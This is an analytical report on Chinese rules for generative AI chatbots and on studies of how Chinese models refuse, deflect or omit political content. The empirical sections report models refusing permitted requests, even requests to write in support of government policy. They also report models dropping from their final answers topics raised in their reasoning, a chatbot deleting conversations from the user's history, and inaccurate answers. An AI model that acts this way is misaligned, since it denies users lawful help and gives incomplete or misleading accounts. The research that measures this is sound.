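The main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Seven government bodies, including the police ministry, issued them on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public. An English translation is available in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

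Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", a list of official virtues such as patriotism and harmony. The same paragraph bans content that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security and interests, harms the nation's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans "fake and harmful information" and the promotion of terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. The article's other paragraphs cover discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and health, and the accuracy of answers.

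The phrase "fake and harmful" may matter because, read literally, it covers only false information that is also harmful. That is closer to the international standard than a ban on all false statements would be. But the Measures don't define the harm or require anyone to prove it.

Article 9 makes a provider legally responsible, as a content producer, for what its chatbot generates. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (for instance, by further training), and report to the authorities.

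Article 17 reuses the 2018 category. A generative AI service with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation needs a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithms with the regulator. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) find the same criterion in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and in the deep synthesis provisions in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, their overview of Chinese AI regulation. Inspectors can also require the provider to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work.

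The phrase is close in meaning to "collective-action potential". It fits a discussion forum better than a chatbot, but the 2018 definition is broad enough to cover almost any popular chatbot. The assessment requirement applies to the whole service, so a company can't avoid it by showing that most users ask about nonpolitical topics such as recipes.

Officials substantially revised the Measures after taking public comments on an April 2023 draft. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found that the final version was more tolerant of immature services and put more emphasis on innovation. These changes suggest that suppressing speech was not the government's only aim.

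### From legal duties to test scores

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, gives companies a way to turn these duties into tests. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. It was developed from a February 2024 technical document, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, which have to meet the standard, helped draft it, as did a research institute of the police ministry.

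The letters GB/T mean that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. According to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation, mainly for services that can shape opinion or mobilise the public, so a company that needs to file has a strong reason to follow it. Appendix A lists 31 risks in five groups, and Appendix B describes how to test for them. The table gives the minimum number of keywords and test questions that Appendix B sets for each risk.

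| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | None | 20 |
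| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, danger to health | None | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | None | 20 |

Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a ready-made dataset, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning mainly that it contains one of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it samples again and discards any source that exceeds the same limit.

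The company then filters the remaining data using keywords, classifiers and human spot checks. To test the result, reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be free of the listed risks. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98 per cent of that sample must be acceptable.

The company's keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated at least once a week. The minimums in the table cover 2,500 of them, all in the groups on socialist values and discrimination, and the company chooses the other 7,500. With weekly updates, the company can add the name of a person or a protest within days. Models that run on a user's own phone or computer must also check answers against a keyword list and update it when the device goes online.

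To test the model's answers, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it monthly. Testers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model and have people judge the answers, then repeat the test with automatic tools as the judges. In both tests, at least 90 per cent of the answers must contain none of the risks. The standard sets the 90 per cent requirement in its main text and gives the details of the question bank in its appendix, labelled "for Reference".

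Another bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, including at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. A separate bank holds at least 500 questions that it should not refuse, with at least 20 on each of several subjects, including China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of the others.

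These pass rates are less strict than they look because they are averages. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the minimum of 50 about harm to the national image makes up only 2.5 per cent, so a model that failed all 50 could still pass if it did well on the rest. But a company whose model passes still has duties under Article 14 of the Interim Measures if it later discovers a forbidden answer. The translators also doubt whether regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they release new models.

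### What counts as safety

The standard groups political speech with familiar online harms. It lists harm to the national image between subversion and separatism, a few lines above terrorism and pornography, and classifies all of them as violations of core socialist values. The tests then combine all failures into one score, so an answer that makes China look bad counts as one failure, the same as an answer that reveals somebody's home address.

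Combining the risks lets a company use the same sampling and staff for all of them, but it also makes the system harder to judge from outside. If a company reports that 94 per cent of its model's answers are safe, outsiders can't tell from that figure whether the model seldom leaks personal data or seldom criticises the party.

The standard's minimum requirements give some indication of priorities. It requires 200 keywords and 50 test questions for harm to the national image, but 20 questions and no keywords for danger to somebody's physical or mental health. Part of the gap may exist because keywords work better for banned names than for bad medical advice, but that doesn't explain the difference in test questions. The standard also requires 50 questions for each discrimination risk, so the heavier testing isn't limited to politics.

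The standard lists falsehood in two places. "False and harmful information" belongs to the group on socialist values. Answers that are merely inaccurate belong to the last group, which mainly concerns services such as medicine and finance, and they count only if they are grossly inconsistent with "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". Scientific knowledge is a sensible test for a chatbot that gives health advice, but mainstream perception is a poor test for politics. A government that controls the news can influence what most people believe, and a true but unfamiliar report would then fail.

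Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The standard's own English title uses "security requirements", while CSET's translators chose "safety" because most of the text concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. Sheehan and Singer note that the double meaning makes it harder to distinguish extreme AI risks from the policing of sensitive political topics. An English reader who sees that a Chinese model passed a "safety" test may assume the test was much narrower than it was.

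### The 2026 rules on AI companions and agents

In 2026 regulators turned to chatbots that act as friends or partners. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) had opened a draft for public comment on 27 December 2025, which banned content that spread rumours and disrupted economic and social order. An English summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025), also described a ban on "rumors that disrupt economic and social order".

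The final measures omit that condition. Five departments issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. In the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 8 bans generating content that spreads rumours and doesn't mention disorder. The article-by-article summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) has the same wording. The final text also expands the political list, adding subversion, overthrow of the socialist system, separatism, "historical nihilism" (the party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own) and the incitement of confrontation between groups.

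The change weakens the case that the clause is aimed at harm, because the drafters had included a harm condition and then dropped it. They may only have been tidying the wording, since the final clause is a list of very short phrases like those in older rules. Other changes narrowed the rules. The draft's bans applied to both users and providers, but those in the final Article 8 apply only to providers. The final measures also exclude services without continuing emotional interaction, such as customer service, work assistants and chatbots that answer factual questions. Those general chatbots remain under the 2023 Measures.

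Most of the new text has nothing to do with politics. The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that its central concern is how human-like machines can manipulate people. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, let them leave a conversation easily, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user appears suicidal. These protections address specific harms, and a government could want all of them without caring what a chatbot says about its leaders.

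On 8 May 2026, regulators issued separate guidelines for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists four areas of action: technical foundations, safety and security, applications, and industrial cooperation. None is specifically about rumours or political content. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* adds that agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face compulsory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves.

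The official case for regulating agents rests on much more concrete evidence than the case for controlling rumours. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* cites a national database that recorded 111 vulnerabilities linked to one popular agent, OpenClaw, in two weeks of April. An outside expert can check a software flaw but can rarely check a claim that an answer might disturb society. However, an agent that writes text for the Chinese public is also a generative AI service, so the political rules in Article 4 of the 2023 Measures apply to what it writes.

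### Testing the text

None of these rules requires proof that a political answer would cause harm. The drafters could have written such a requirement, as they did in the companion measures, where the highest fines, between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan, apply only when a violation endangers people's life or health and has harmful consequences. The rumour clause has no such condition. "Harming the nation's image" is even further from a public-order test, since an accurate report on corruption can damage a country's image without causing disorder.

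The rules treat people and companies more moderately than they treat speech. Under the 2023 Measures, a company can first warn a user it finds breaking the law, and regulators can first warn the company. But Article 14 requires the company to remove illegal content, and doesn't let it add a correction or the other side's account instead. Article 12, which requires labels on generated images and video, is a partial exception, because a label can prevent deception while leaving the content available. The bans still apply to labelled content, however, so a clearly labelled satirical video of a leader could still be illegal.

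The limit on training sources can exclude much more than the harmful material it targets. Suppose 6 per cent of the articles on a foreign newspaper's website count as harmful to China's image, and the rest cover football, science and the weather. A company that follows the standard can't use any of the website, even though it could remove the offending articles and keep the rest. The same limit also excludes websites full of pornography or fraud, where rejecting the whole source makes more sense.

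No provision protects a statement because it is true. The 2023 Measures require companies to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data and the accuracy of their answers, but these duties don't create an exception to the political bans. If an accurate answer about a protest would undermine "social stability", the company still must not generate it. Declining to answer satisfies the ban and carries little legal risk.

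These failures don't always show pretext, because much of the text states its political aims openly. Article 4 begins with socialist values and lists subversion before falsehood. A regulator who uses that article to block a call to end one-party rule is applying its stated purpose, however objectionable. The suspicion of pretext is stronger when officials present the same restriction as a fight against rumours, or when a company describes it to users abroad simply as safety.

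### The limit on refusals

The best evidence that the standard isn't meant to silence chatbots is its numerical limit on refusals, which few regulators anywhere have set. Under the main text, companies must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. A model fails part of the assessment if it refuses more than 5 per cent of the permitted questions, or if it answers too many forbidden ones. Since the permitted questions must cover China's political system and history, a company can't pass by blocking every mention of either.

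How much the limit protects depends on who sorts the questions. The permitted bank has to cover Chinese history, and the forbidden bank has to cover questions whose answers might undermine "social stability", so "What happened in Beijing in June 1989?" could belong in either. The standard specifies the subjects but not the individual questions. Under Appendix B, a company could put this one in the forbidden bank, where refusing to answer it would improve the company's score, and fill its history quota with questions about the Tang dynasty. If regulators test the model with their own questions, the company has to guess how they have sorted them, much as the employee in Hangzhou described.

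The duties outside the test are also lopsided. The 2023 Measures have no equivalent of Article 14 for mistaken refusals. Users may complain about a service, but the articles on complaints don't give them a right to an answer or an independent review. Companies therefore still have an incentive to block too much until they reach the 5 per cent limit.

A company near that limit can give the official account instead of refusing. Under the standard, this counts as an answer, and it is unlikely to register as a political risk. The limit may therefore reduce refusals without making the answers more truthful.

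## What Chinese models refuse to do

Years before chatbots became popular, political scientists used deleted social media posts to work out what Chinese censors feared. For the best-known study, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) used software to download posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them. They then checked the posts repeatedly and found that about 13 per cent had disappeared.

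King and colleagues compared two theories of censorship. Under the state critique theory, censors remove criticism of the government. Under the theory of collective-action potential, they remove anything that might help people act together without official direction, even if it praises the government.

To tell the theories apart, the researchers found 87 bursts of posts and identified the event behind each. When the event was a protest or something similar, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at other times. When it was a government policy or ordinary news, the share fell slightly. Censors removed both supportive and critical posts about protests, and they were no more likely to remove harsh criticism of the state than other posts.

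One of the most heavily censored subjects wasn't political. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour spread through Zhejiang province that the iodine in salt protects people from radiation, and people rushed to buy salt. Censors could have deleted the rumour because it was misinformation, but they removed it much more often from local websites than from national ones, which suggests that they were mainly worried about local crowds.

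King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, tested the theory by experiment. Assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and wrote 1,200 posts, according to PDEL's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, a project summary from the University of California, San Diego. Censors allowed criticism of top leaders but removed posts about real-world protests, even those that praised the government. They left up posts about protests outside mainland China.

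These findings have limits. The 2011 data missed posts that automatic filters held back before publication, and the experiment found such filters on two-thirds of the sites. Neither study measured how much people left unwritten because they feared arrest. Censors also removed criticism of censorship itself, which is hard to explain by a fear of crowds.

But Jennifer Pan, one of the three researchers, has since written with Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), that on some topics, including Taiwan and ethnic minorities, censors remove views that depart from the official position. The 2011 data also predate Xi Jinping's leadership and the chatbot rules, which ban harming the nation's image.

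### What each motive would predict for a chatbot

King and colleagues explain that Chinese officials defend limits on independent groups on public-order grounds, as a way to protect the public from factions and chaos. But protests have also brought down authoritarian governments, so an official who cared only about keeping the party in power would remove the same posts as one who sincerely feared disorder. The social media findings therefore fit both motives about equally well.

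Researchers can separate these motives better with chatbots, because they can write the requests themselves. The most useful request is for help with an opinion piece that one person is writing alone. A company that sincerely wanted to protect public order would have little reason to refuse it. A company that wanted to suppress dissent would refuse to help with critical pieces but would help with supportive ones.

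If a model helped organise pro-government rallies but not opposition ones, that would be strong evidence of a rule against dissent. Refusing both is only weak evidence that the concern for public order is sincere, because a ruling party loses little by blocking its own supporters' rallies as well.

A frightened company might simply avoid Chinese politics. Its model would then refuse requests about China whether the user wanted praise or criticism, and whether the user was writing alone or organising.

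### An experiment with 216 requests

Liu and colleagues designed an experiment that can distinguish most of these patterns. They wrote 216 political requests about 18 policies, such as a minimum wage, a pension reform and rules for online speech. In each request, an "ordinary citizen" asks for help with something lawful and nonviolent.

Half of the requests have high collective-action potential, meaning that the user wants to organise a protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting in two cities at the same time. In the other half, the user wants to research and write something alone. Half of the requests support the government's policy and half oppose it. Each request comes in three versions, which name two Chinese cities, two cities in a foreign democracy, or two invented towns. For example, the same strike might take place in Guangzhou and Wuhan, in Lyon and Marseille, or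 in Riverton and Oakvale. The versions differ only in the cities and the name of the government.

The researchers sent each request to ten models in English, starting a new conversation each time. Four were leading Chinese models: ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Two AI reviewers classified the answers. People rechecked a sample of 480 without seeing the AI labels and largely agreed with them.

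The Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests about China, 24.0 per cent of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those about a fictional place. The foreign and fictional rates are close, so naming a real place can't explain the higher rate for China. Kimi supplied a practical plan when the user wanted to organise a petition in Canadian cities, but when the cities were Chinese, it withheld the plan and pointed the user to official channels.

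Averaged over all three settings, the Chinese models refused 32.6 per cent of the requests to write alone and 59.7 per cent of the requests to organise, a difference of 27.1 percentage points. Their refusal rate was 15.0 points higher for requests that opposed the government than for those that supported it. The table shows how often they refused each combination.

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
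|---|---|---|
| Write something alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organise other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused more than half of the requests to organise peaceful support for a government. This fits the social media findings, and would be surprising if the companies wanted only to silence opponents. But the models also refused 42 per cent of the requests for criticism that didn't involve organising anyone, and a fear of crowds doesn't explain those refusals.

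The averages hide large differences between companies that all operate under the same national rules.

| Model | Refusals, China | Refusals, foreign democracy | Effect of organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |

DeepSeek refused nearly all requests about China, at almost the same rate whether or not the user wanted to organise people. It seems to avoid the subject of China in general rather than organising in particular. Whether a request involved organising made much more difference to Doubao, but Doubao also refused most requests about France, Japan and other democracies. If Chinese law required one clear boundary, the companies' models would probably have refused more similar requests.

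### Why the gap between countries is hard to interpret

All the foreign countries in the experiment were democracies. Organising a strike is much more likely to lead to arrest in China than in France, so a model trained to keep users out of trouble might refuse more requests about China for that reason. Requests about Vietnam or Russia would have helped to show whether the Chinese models protect their own government or are cautious about repressive countries in general.

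The American models' refusals make it a serious possibility that Chinese models refuse some requests out of concern for users. The American models refused 22.9 per cent of the requests about China, 0.3 per cent of those about fictional places and none of those about foreign democracies. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that American models sometimes apply the restrictions of authoritarian countries to users elsewhere, according to Fortune (2026). But concern for users can't easily explain why a Chinese model would refuse to help someone write in favour of a government policy.

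The study also compared the two countries' models directly, but the result was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues matched 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections and staging coups, with 58 harmful requests that weren't political. The Chinese models refused 88.8 per cent of the political requests and all of the others. The American models refused 64.7 per cent of the political requests and 94.3 per cent of the others. The gap between the two groups of models was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests.

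To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers tried all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four. The difference was at least as large in 17 of them, which gives a p-value of 0.243, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference also disappeared when they left out the two most permissive American models. Moreover, refusing to help rig an election isn't suppression of dissent. These figures therefore don't show that Chinese models as a group are unusually restrictive about politics.

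When the researchers repeated the main experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, at about 30 points, but the gap between China and foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to 18. Many of the answers in Chinese were deflections, which explains only part of the change.

Liu and colleagues decline to say what causes these patterns. Nervous companies may be over-blocking, as described earlier. Ordinary safety training may also have taught the models to avoid anything that sounds sensitive, or the cause may be the training data, which can include state media. The experiment measured only the answers, so it can't show which explanation is right.

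### Factual questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five foreign ones, repeating each question up to 100 times. They compiled the questions in June 2023, shortly before the Chinese government issued its chatbot rules. They drew on Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events whose discussion censors had removed from social media.

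When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The foreign models, versions of GPT and Llama, refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent.

The Chinese models refused more often than the others, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. If the Chinese models refused more because they were less capable, or because their developers had different data and customers, the gap should have been similar on those questions. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made less difference than whether the model was Chinese.

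Regulation may also have increased refusals. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the 2023 Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the later Chinese models. But the comparison includes only one early model, and Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. They don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

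Answering a question about a jailed writer doesn't organise a protest, although an official could argue that accurate accounts of past protests encourage new ones. That argument can't justify everything the models refused. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and they suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

### Deflection and the limits of counting refusals

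A count of refusals can miss deflections, depending on how researchers define a refusal. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it only sent the user to official channels. They didn't count answers that gave some of the requested help but hedged it heavily or steered the user elsewhere.

These partly helpful answers made up about 23 per cent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent of those in English. Counting them as failures to help widened the gap between China and foreign democracies in the Chinese-language test from 18 to 32 points. A study that used only English, or counted only refusals, would underestimate what Chinese-speaking users lose. China's safety standard limits refusals, which may encourage models to give partly helpful answers instead.

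Deflection is harder to measure than refusal because it requires a judgment about how much help is enough. Telling a user in Shanghai how to apply for a protest permit could be a way to avoid the request or the most useful advice available. The two AI reviewers mostly agreed on refusals but often disagreed about whether an answer was fully or only partly helpful.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before its final answer, so Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) could check whether subjects in the reasoning were missing from the answer. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, they asked the model in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China.

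Only 12 topics, or 1.9 per cent, produced an error message or an empty reply. For another 72 topics, or 11.1 per cent, the reasoning used words from the question but the final answer contained none of them. An audit that counted only errors and empty replies would have missed 72 of the 84 cases. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II, produced either result.

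The 72 answers were mostly about criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. This makes the pattern look political, but it doesn't show which of the two subjects mattered more. Matching words is also a crude test, because an answer could discuss a topic without using the matched words.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for milder changes. They had another DeepSeek model, V3, write answers from R1's reasoning and compared these with R1's own answers. R1's answers about specific events less often included words such as "media", "oversight" and "participation", and frequently left out "transparency". Its answers on general themes more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the party newspaper, People's Daily. This evidence is much weaker than the 72 missing topics, because two models may choose different words for reasons of style, and "innovation"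 is also common in writing that isn't propaganda.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) shows how the method of counting can change a comparison between companies. Its dataset, PSP, has 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half are based on tweets that Twitter removed or withheld in five countries. The other half began as prompts on subjects sensitive in China, which a DeepSeek model adapted to several other countries.

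The researchers tested seven models and separated complete refusals from partial ones, in which a model objects but still gives some help. OpenAI's GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model each refused about 48 per cent of the prompts completely or partially. Counting only complete refusals makes the DeepSeek model look more permissive, at 26 per cent against GPT-4o's 37 per cent.

In a milder version of the test, the researchers asked only whether the model could answer questions about the topics in each prompt. The DeepSeek model completely refused 11.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the model that DeepSeek had trained further to make it. Llama gave many more partial refusals, and including these brings the totals to 18.3 per cent for DeepSeek and 20.8 per cent for Llama. DeepSeek's training therefore seems to have affected whether refusals were complete or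 partial more than how often the model refused.

The models refused prompts about China and Russia most often, and prompts about the United States and France least often. Yadav and colleagues nonetheless conclude that refusals don't differ across countries, apparently because models that refuse a lot do so for every country. But models can keep roughly the same ranking for every country and still refuse prompts about some countries more than others. The prompts also differed in more than the country named, so some may have been more provocative. And the researchers deliberately left out omission and selective framing, which Qiu and colleagues were trying to detect.

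Some wrong answers also keep information from users. Pan and Xu classified an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. Two of the other Chinese models were also in that lower range, so ordinary mistakes explain some of the inaccurate answers.

Other wrong answers are harder to excuse. One answer from a Chinese model described internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another said there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. A third identified Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons work. If the restrictions were meant to stop falsehoods, a company would have good reason to correct these answers, and the facts are easy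 to find outside China.

Studies that query models through a programming interface can also miss what happens in the consumer app. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a change of topic, and the whole conversation then disappeared from the user's history. A user who wanted to complain about the refusal would no longer have a record of it.

### What the refusals say about harm, necessity and even enforcement

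None of the 216 requests in the main experiment mentions violence, except to rule it out. A cautious company might still refuse to help organise a strike because it could lead to disorder, but any danger in one person's opinion piece about pensions is much harder to identify.

The 42 per cent refusal rate for solo criticism averages requests about China with requests about democracies and invented towns, so it understates how often the Chinese models refuse solo criticism of China. A minimum rate for China can be calculated from the totals published by Liu and colleagues. The models refused 248 of the 288 requests about China. Half of the 288 were requests to organise people. Even if the models refused all 144 of those, they also refused at least 104 of the 144 requests to write alone. They refused only 51 solo requests in support of any government, so at least 53 of the 104 were for criticism.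 That is at least 74 per cent of the 72 requests for solo criticism of Chinese policy.

The wording of some requests may have raised this figure. For three of the 18 policies, the user who wanted to write alone asked for help with a "strike brief", and the word "strike" might have triggered refusals. But even if the models refused all 12 of those requests, they still refused at least 41 of the other 60.

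The same totals show that organising raised refusals by at most 28 points in requests about China and by at least 26 points in the others. This casts doubt on the idea that the models are especially sensitive to crowds in China, because organising should then have raised refusals most there. The increase for requests about China was limited partly because the models already refused so many of the solo ones that the rate had little room to rise.

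Liu and colleagues also included a few harmless community activities, such as a book drive and a tree-planting day. Organising raised refusals by only about 8 points for these, which suggests the models react to political gatherings more than to gatherings in general. But there were only six activities, two of them in China, and chance could explain the difference according to one of the two statistical tests.

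The evidence against the companies is stronger on necessity. When asked to label the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four Chinese models (DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) correctly labelled the solo political requests as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time. A company worried only about crowds could use this ability to allow criticism and refuse requests to organise people. The fourth model, Doubao, declined to do the labelling 62 times, and 61 of those cases were political requests to organise people in China.

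The American models show that a company can restrict help with organising and still let people write what they think. They refused only 2 of 432 solo requests for help criticising Chinese policy, but the study's regression results imply that they refused about two-thirds of the requests to organise opposition in China.

Enforcement was uneven, but far less so than in the earlier worked example, where the gap was tenfold. The Chinese models were 1.2 times as likely to refuse requests to organise against the government as requests to organise in support of it, and 1.8 times as likely to refuse solo writing that criticised the government as solo writing that praised it. If they had refused solo criticism at the same rate as solo praise, they would have refused 51 of the critical requests instead of 90, so about 43 per cent of those refusals depended on which side the user took. The American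 models were less even-handed than the Chinese ones about organising in China, refusing about two-thirds of the requests to organise opposition but about a quarter of the requests to organise support.

Chinese models refused at least 32 of the 72 requests to write in support of Chinese policy with nobody else involved, which is difficult to explain as suppression of dissent. A party that wants to silence its critics gains nothing when a chatbot won't help a citizen praise its pension reform. But a company that is afraid of making a mistake about Chinese politics benefits from avoiding the subject altogether. If regulators consider these refusals a mistake, they could have companies add such requests to the bank of questions that a model should not refuse.

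## China's campaign against AI-made rumours

In 2026 Chinese police published dozens of cases, many involving AI, in which they punished people for spreading rumours. Police name a harm in such cases, whereas a Chinese chatbot can refuse a request without anyone naming the harm an answer would have caused. The cases make the public-order rationale look stronger than the chatbot rules do, because most of the stories were invented and many were about disasters.

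Few governments would dispute the cyber police's reasoning. The police said in June 2026 that false information about casualties, traffic safety and food can easily cause panic and disrupt social order, according to Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors*.

### The ten cases of November 2026

The police ministry's cybersecurity bureau published ten cases on 24 November as part of the "Clean Internet 2026" campaign. The table is based on the Chinese text reprinted by IT之家.

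| What the person made with AI | Harm alleged | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the Zhangjiajie glass bridge collapsing | Panic, disruption of public order | Criminal |
| Video of a flooded night market in Guangzhou | Panic, disruption of public order | Criminal |
| Images of himself as a police officer | Misled users, disruption of public order | Criminal |
| Report of a seizure of smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan | Confusion, disruption of public order | Administrative |
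| Posts in which a performer complained that a show had been halted | Bad influence, disruption of public order | Administrative |
| Story of a student whose university entrance papers had been swapped | Disruption of admissions and exams | Administrative |
| Video of a factory making poisonous artificial rice | Panic, disruption of public order | Administrative |
| Report of norovirus closing schools in four provinces | Local panic, disruption of public order | Administrative |
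| Video claiming that a school's uniforms contained plastic | Misled users, disruption of public order | Administrative |
| A public figure's likeness, used to sell goods on a livestream | Misled users, very bad influence | Administrative |

"Criminal" here means "criminal compulsory measures", steps such as detention or bail that police take before a trial. It doesn't mean that a court has convicted anyone.

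The notices give much stronger evidence that the stories were false than that they caused harm. Police found that there had been no flood at the night market and no norovirus outbreak, and that the student didn't exist. But they alleged panic in only four of the ten cases, and gave no count of emergency calls, closed shops or frightened parents to support the allegation. ABC Color's *China sanciona a autores de bulos creados con IA sobre desastres* (2026) notes that they also didn't say how many people saw the material or what the exact penalties were.

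The severity of the response didn't match the alleged panic either. Police said the rice and norovirus stories had both frightened people, but their makers received administrative penalties. The man in the police uniform faced criminal measures, although police alleged no panic in his case. This may be sensible, since many countries punish impersonating an officer for reasons that have little to do with rumours, but it suggests that the list combines several offences under one heading.

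According to VietNamNet's *Đăng video AI giả mạo sập cầu*, which retells a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, on 26 April Ma posted the AI video of the bridge collapsing, with crashing sounds and screams. Worried residents and tourists telephoned the site's managers to ask what had happened. Other users recognised the video as a fake and reported it, and it was offline by 30 April. The next day Ma posted screenshots of it on several platforms to win more views. Police detained Ma in mid-May.

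This is fairly good evidence for the official case. The telephone calls show that people took the story seriously, and the repost shows that removing the video hadn't stopped Ma. Police could still have tried suspending Ma's accounts before resorting to detention, and the reports don't explain why they didn't.

### Panic, violence and changed opinions

False stories can frighten people into acting, provoke them to violence, or change what they believe. The evidence for these effects varies widely, and officials who speak of "disorder" may mean any of them.

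Panic is the easiest harm to trace to a false story, because people act within hours and leave a record. Nobody would have phoned about a collapsed bridge without the video. In April 2026, a livestreamer in Jiangxi province and three accomplices staged a kidnapping and urged viewers to report it, and many did, according to Global Times' *China’s cybersecurity authorities expose five cases involving staging online rumors, AI-generated misinformation*. The salt rumour after the Fukushima accident emptied shops. These harms are real but usually brief, and an official denial can end most of them.

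A forged official notice is more dangerous, since people have good reason to obey it. Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China's cybersecurity authority reveals* describes a man in Shenzhen who used AI to alter the local government's typhoon safety notices, and another user in the same province who made false notices closing schools and businesses during a flood. Police said the altered typhoon notices had affected relief work. They gave no example of a rescue that went wrong, but anyone who follows a false safety notice in a typhoon could die.

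The clearest evidence that rumours can lead to violence comes from India. In 2017 and 2018, messages on WhatsApp warned that strangers were kidnapping children, and mobs killed more than two dozen people across several states. In July 2018, villagers in Rainpada, Maharashtra, beat five travelling men to death. The causal link in such cases is strong, because the attackers accused their victims of exactly what the messages described and had no earlier quarrel with them. But millions of people received similar warnings and attacked nobody, so local fears and distrust of the police must also have mattered.

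WhatsApp responded by limiting users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. This slowed every message without anyone having to decide which were true, and it punished nobody. A government worried mainly about the speed of rumours could use this milder remedy, although it would also slow true warnings.

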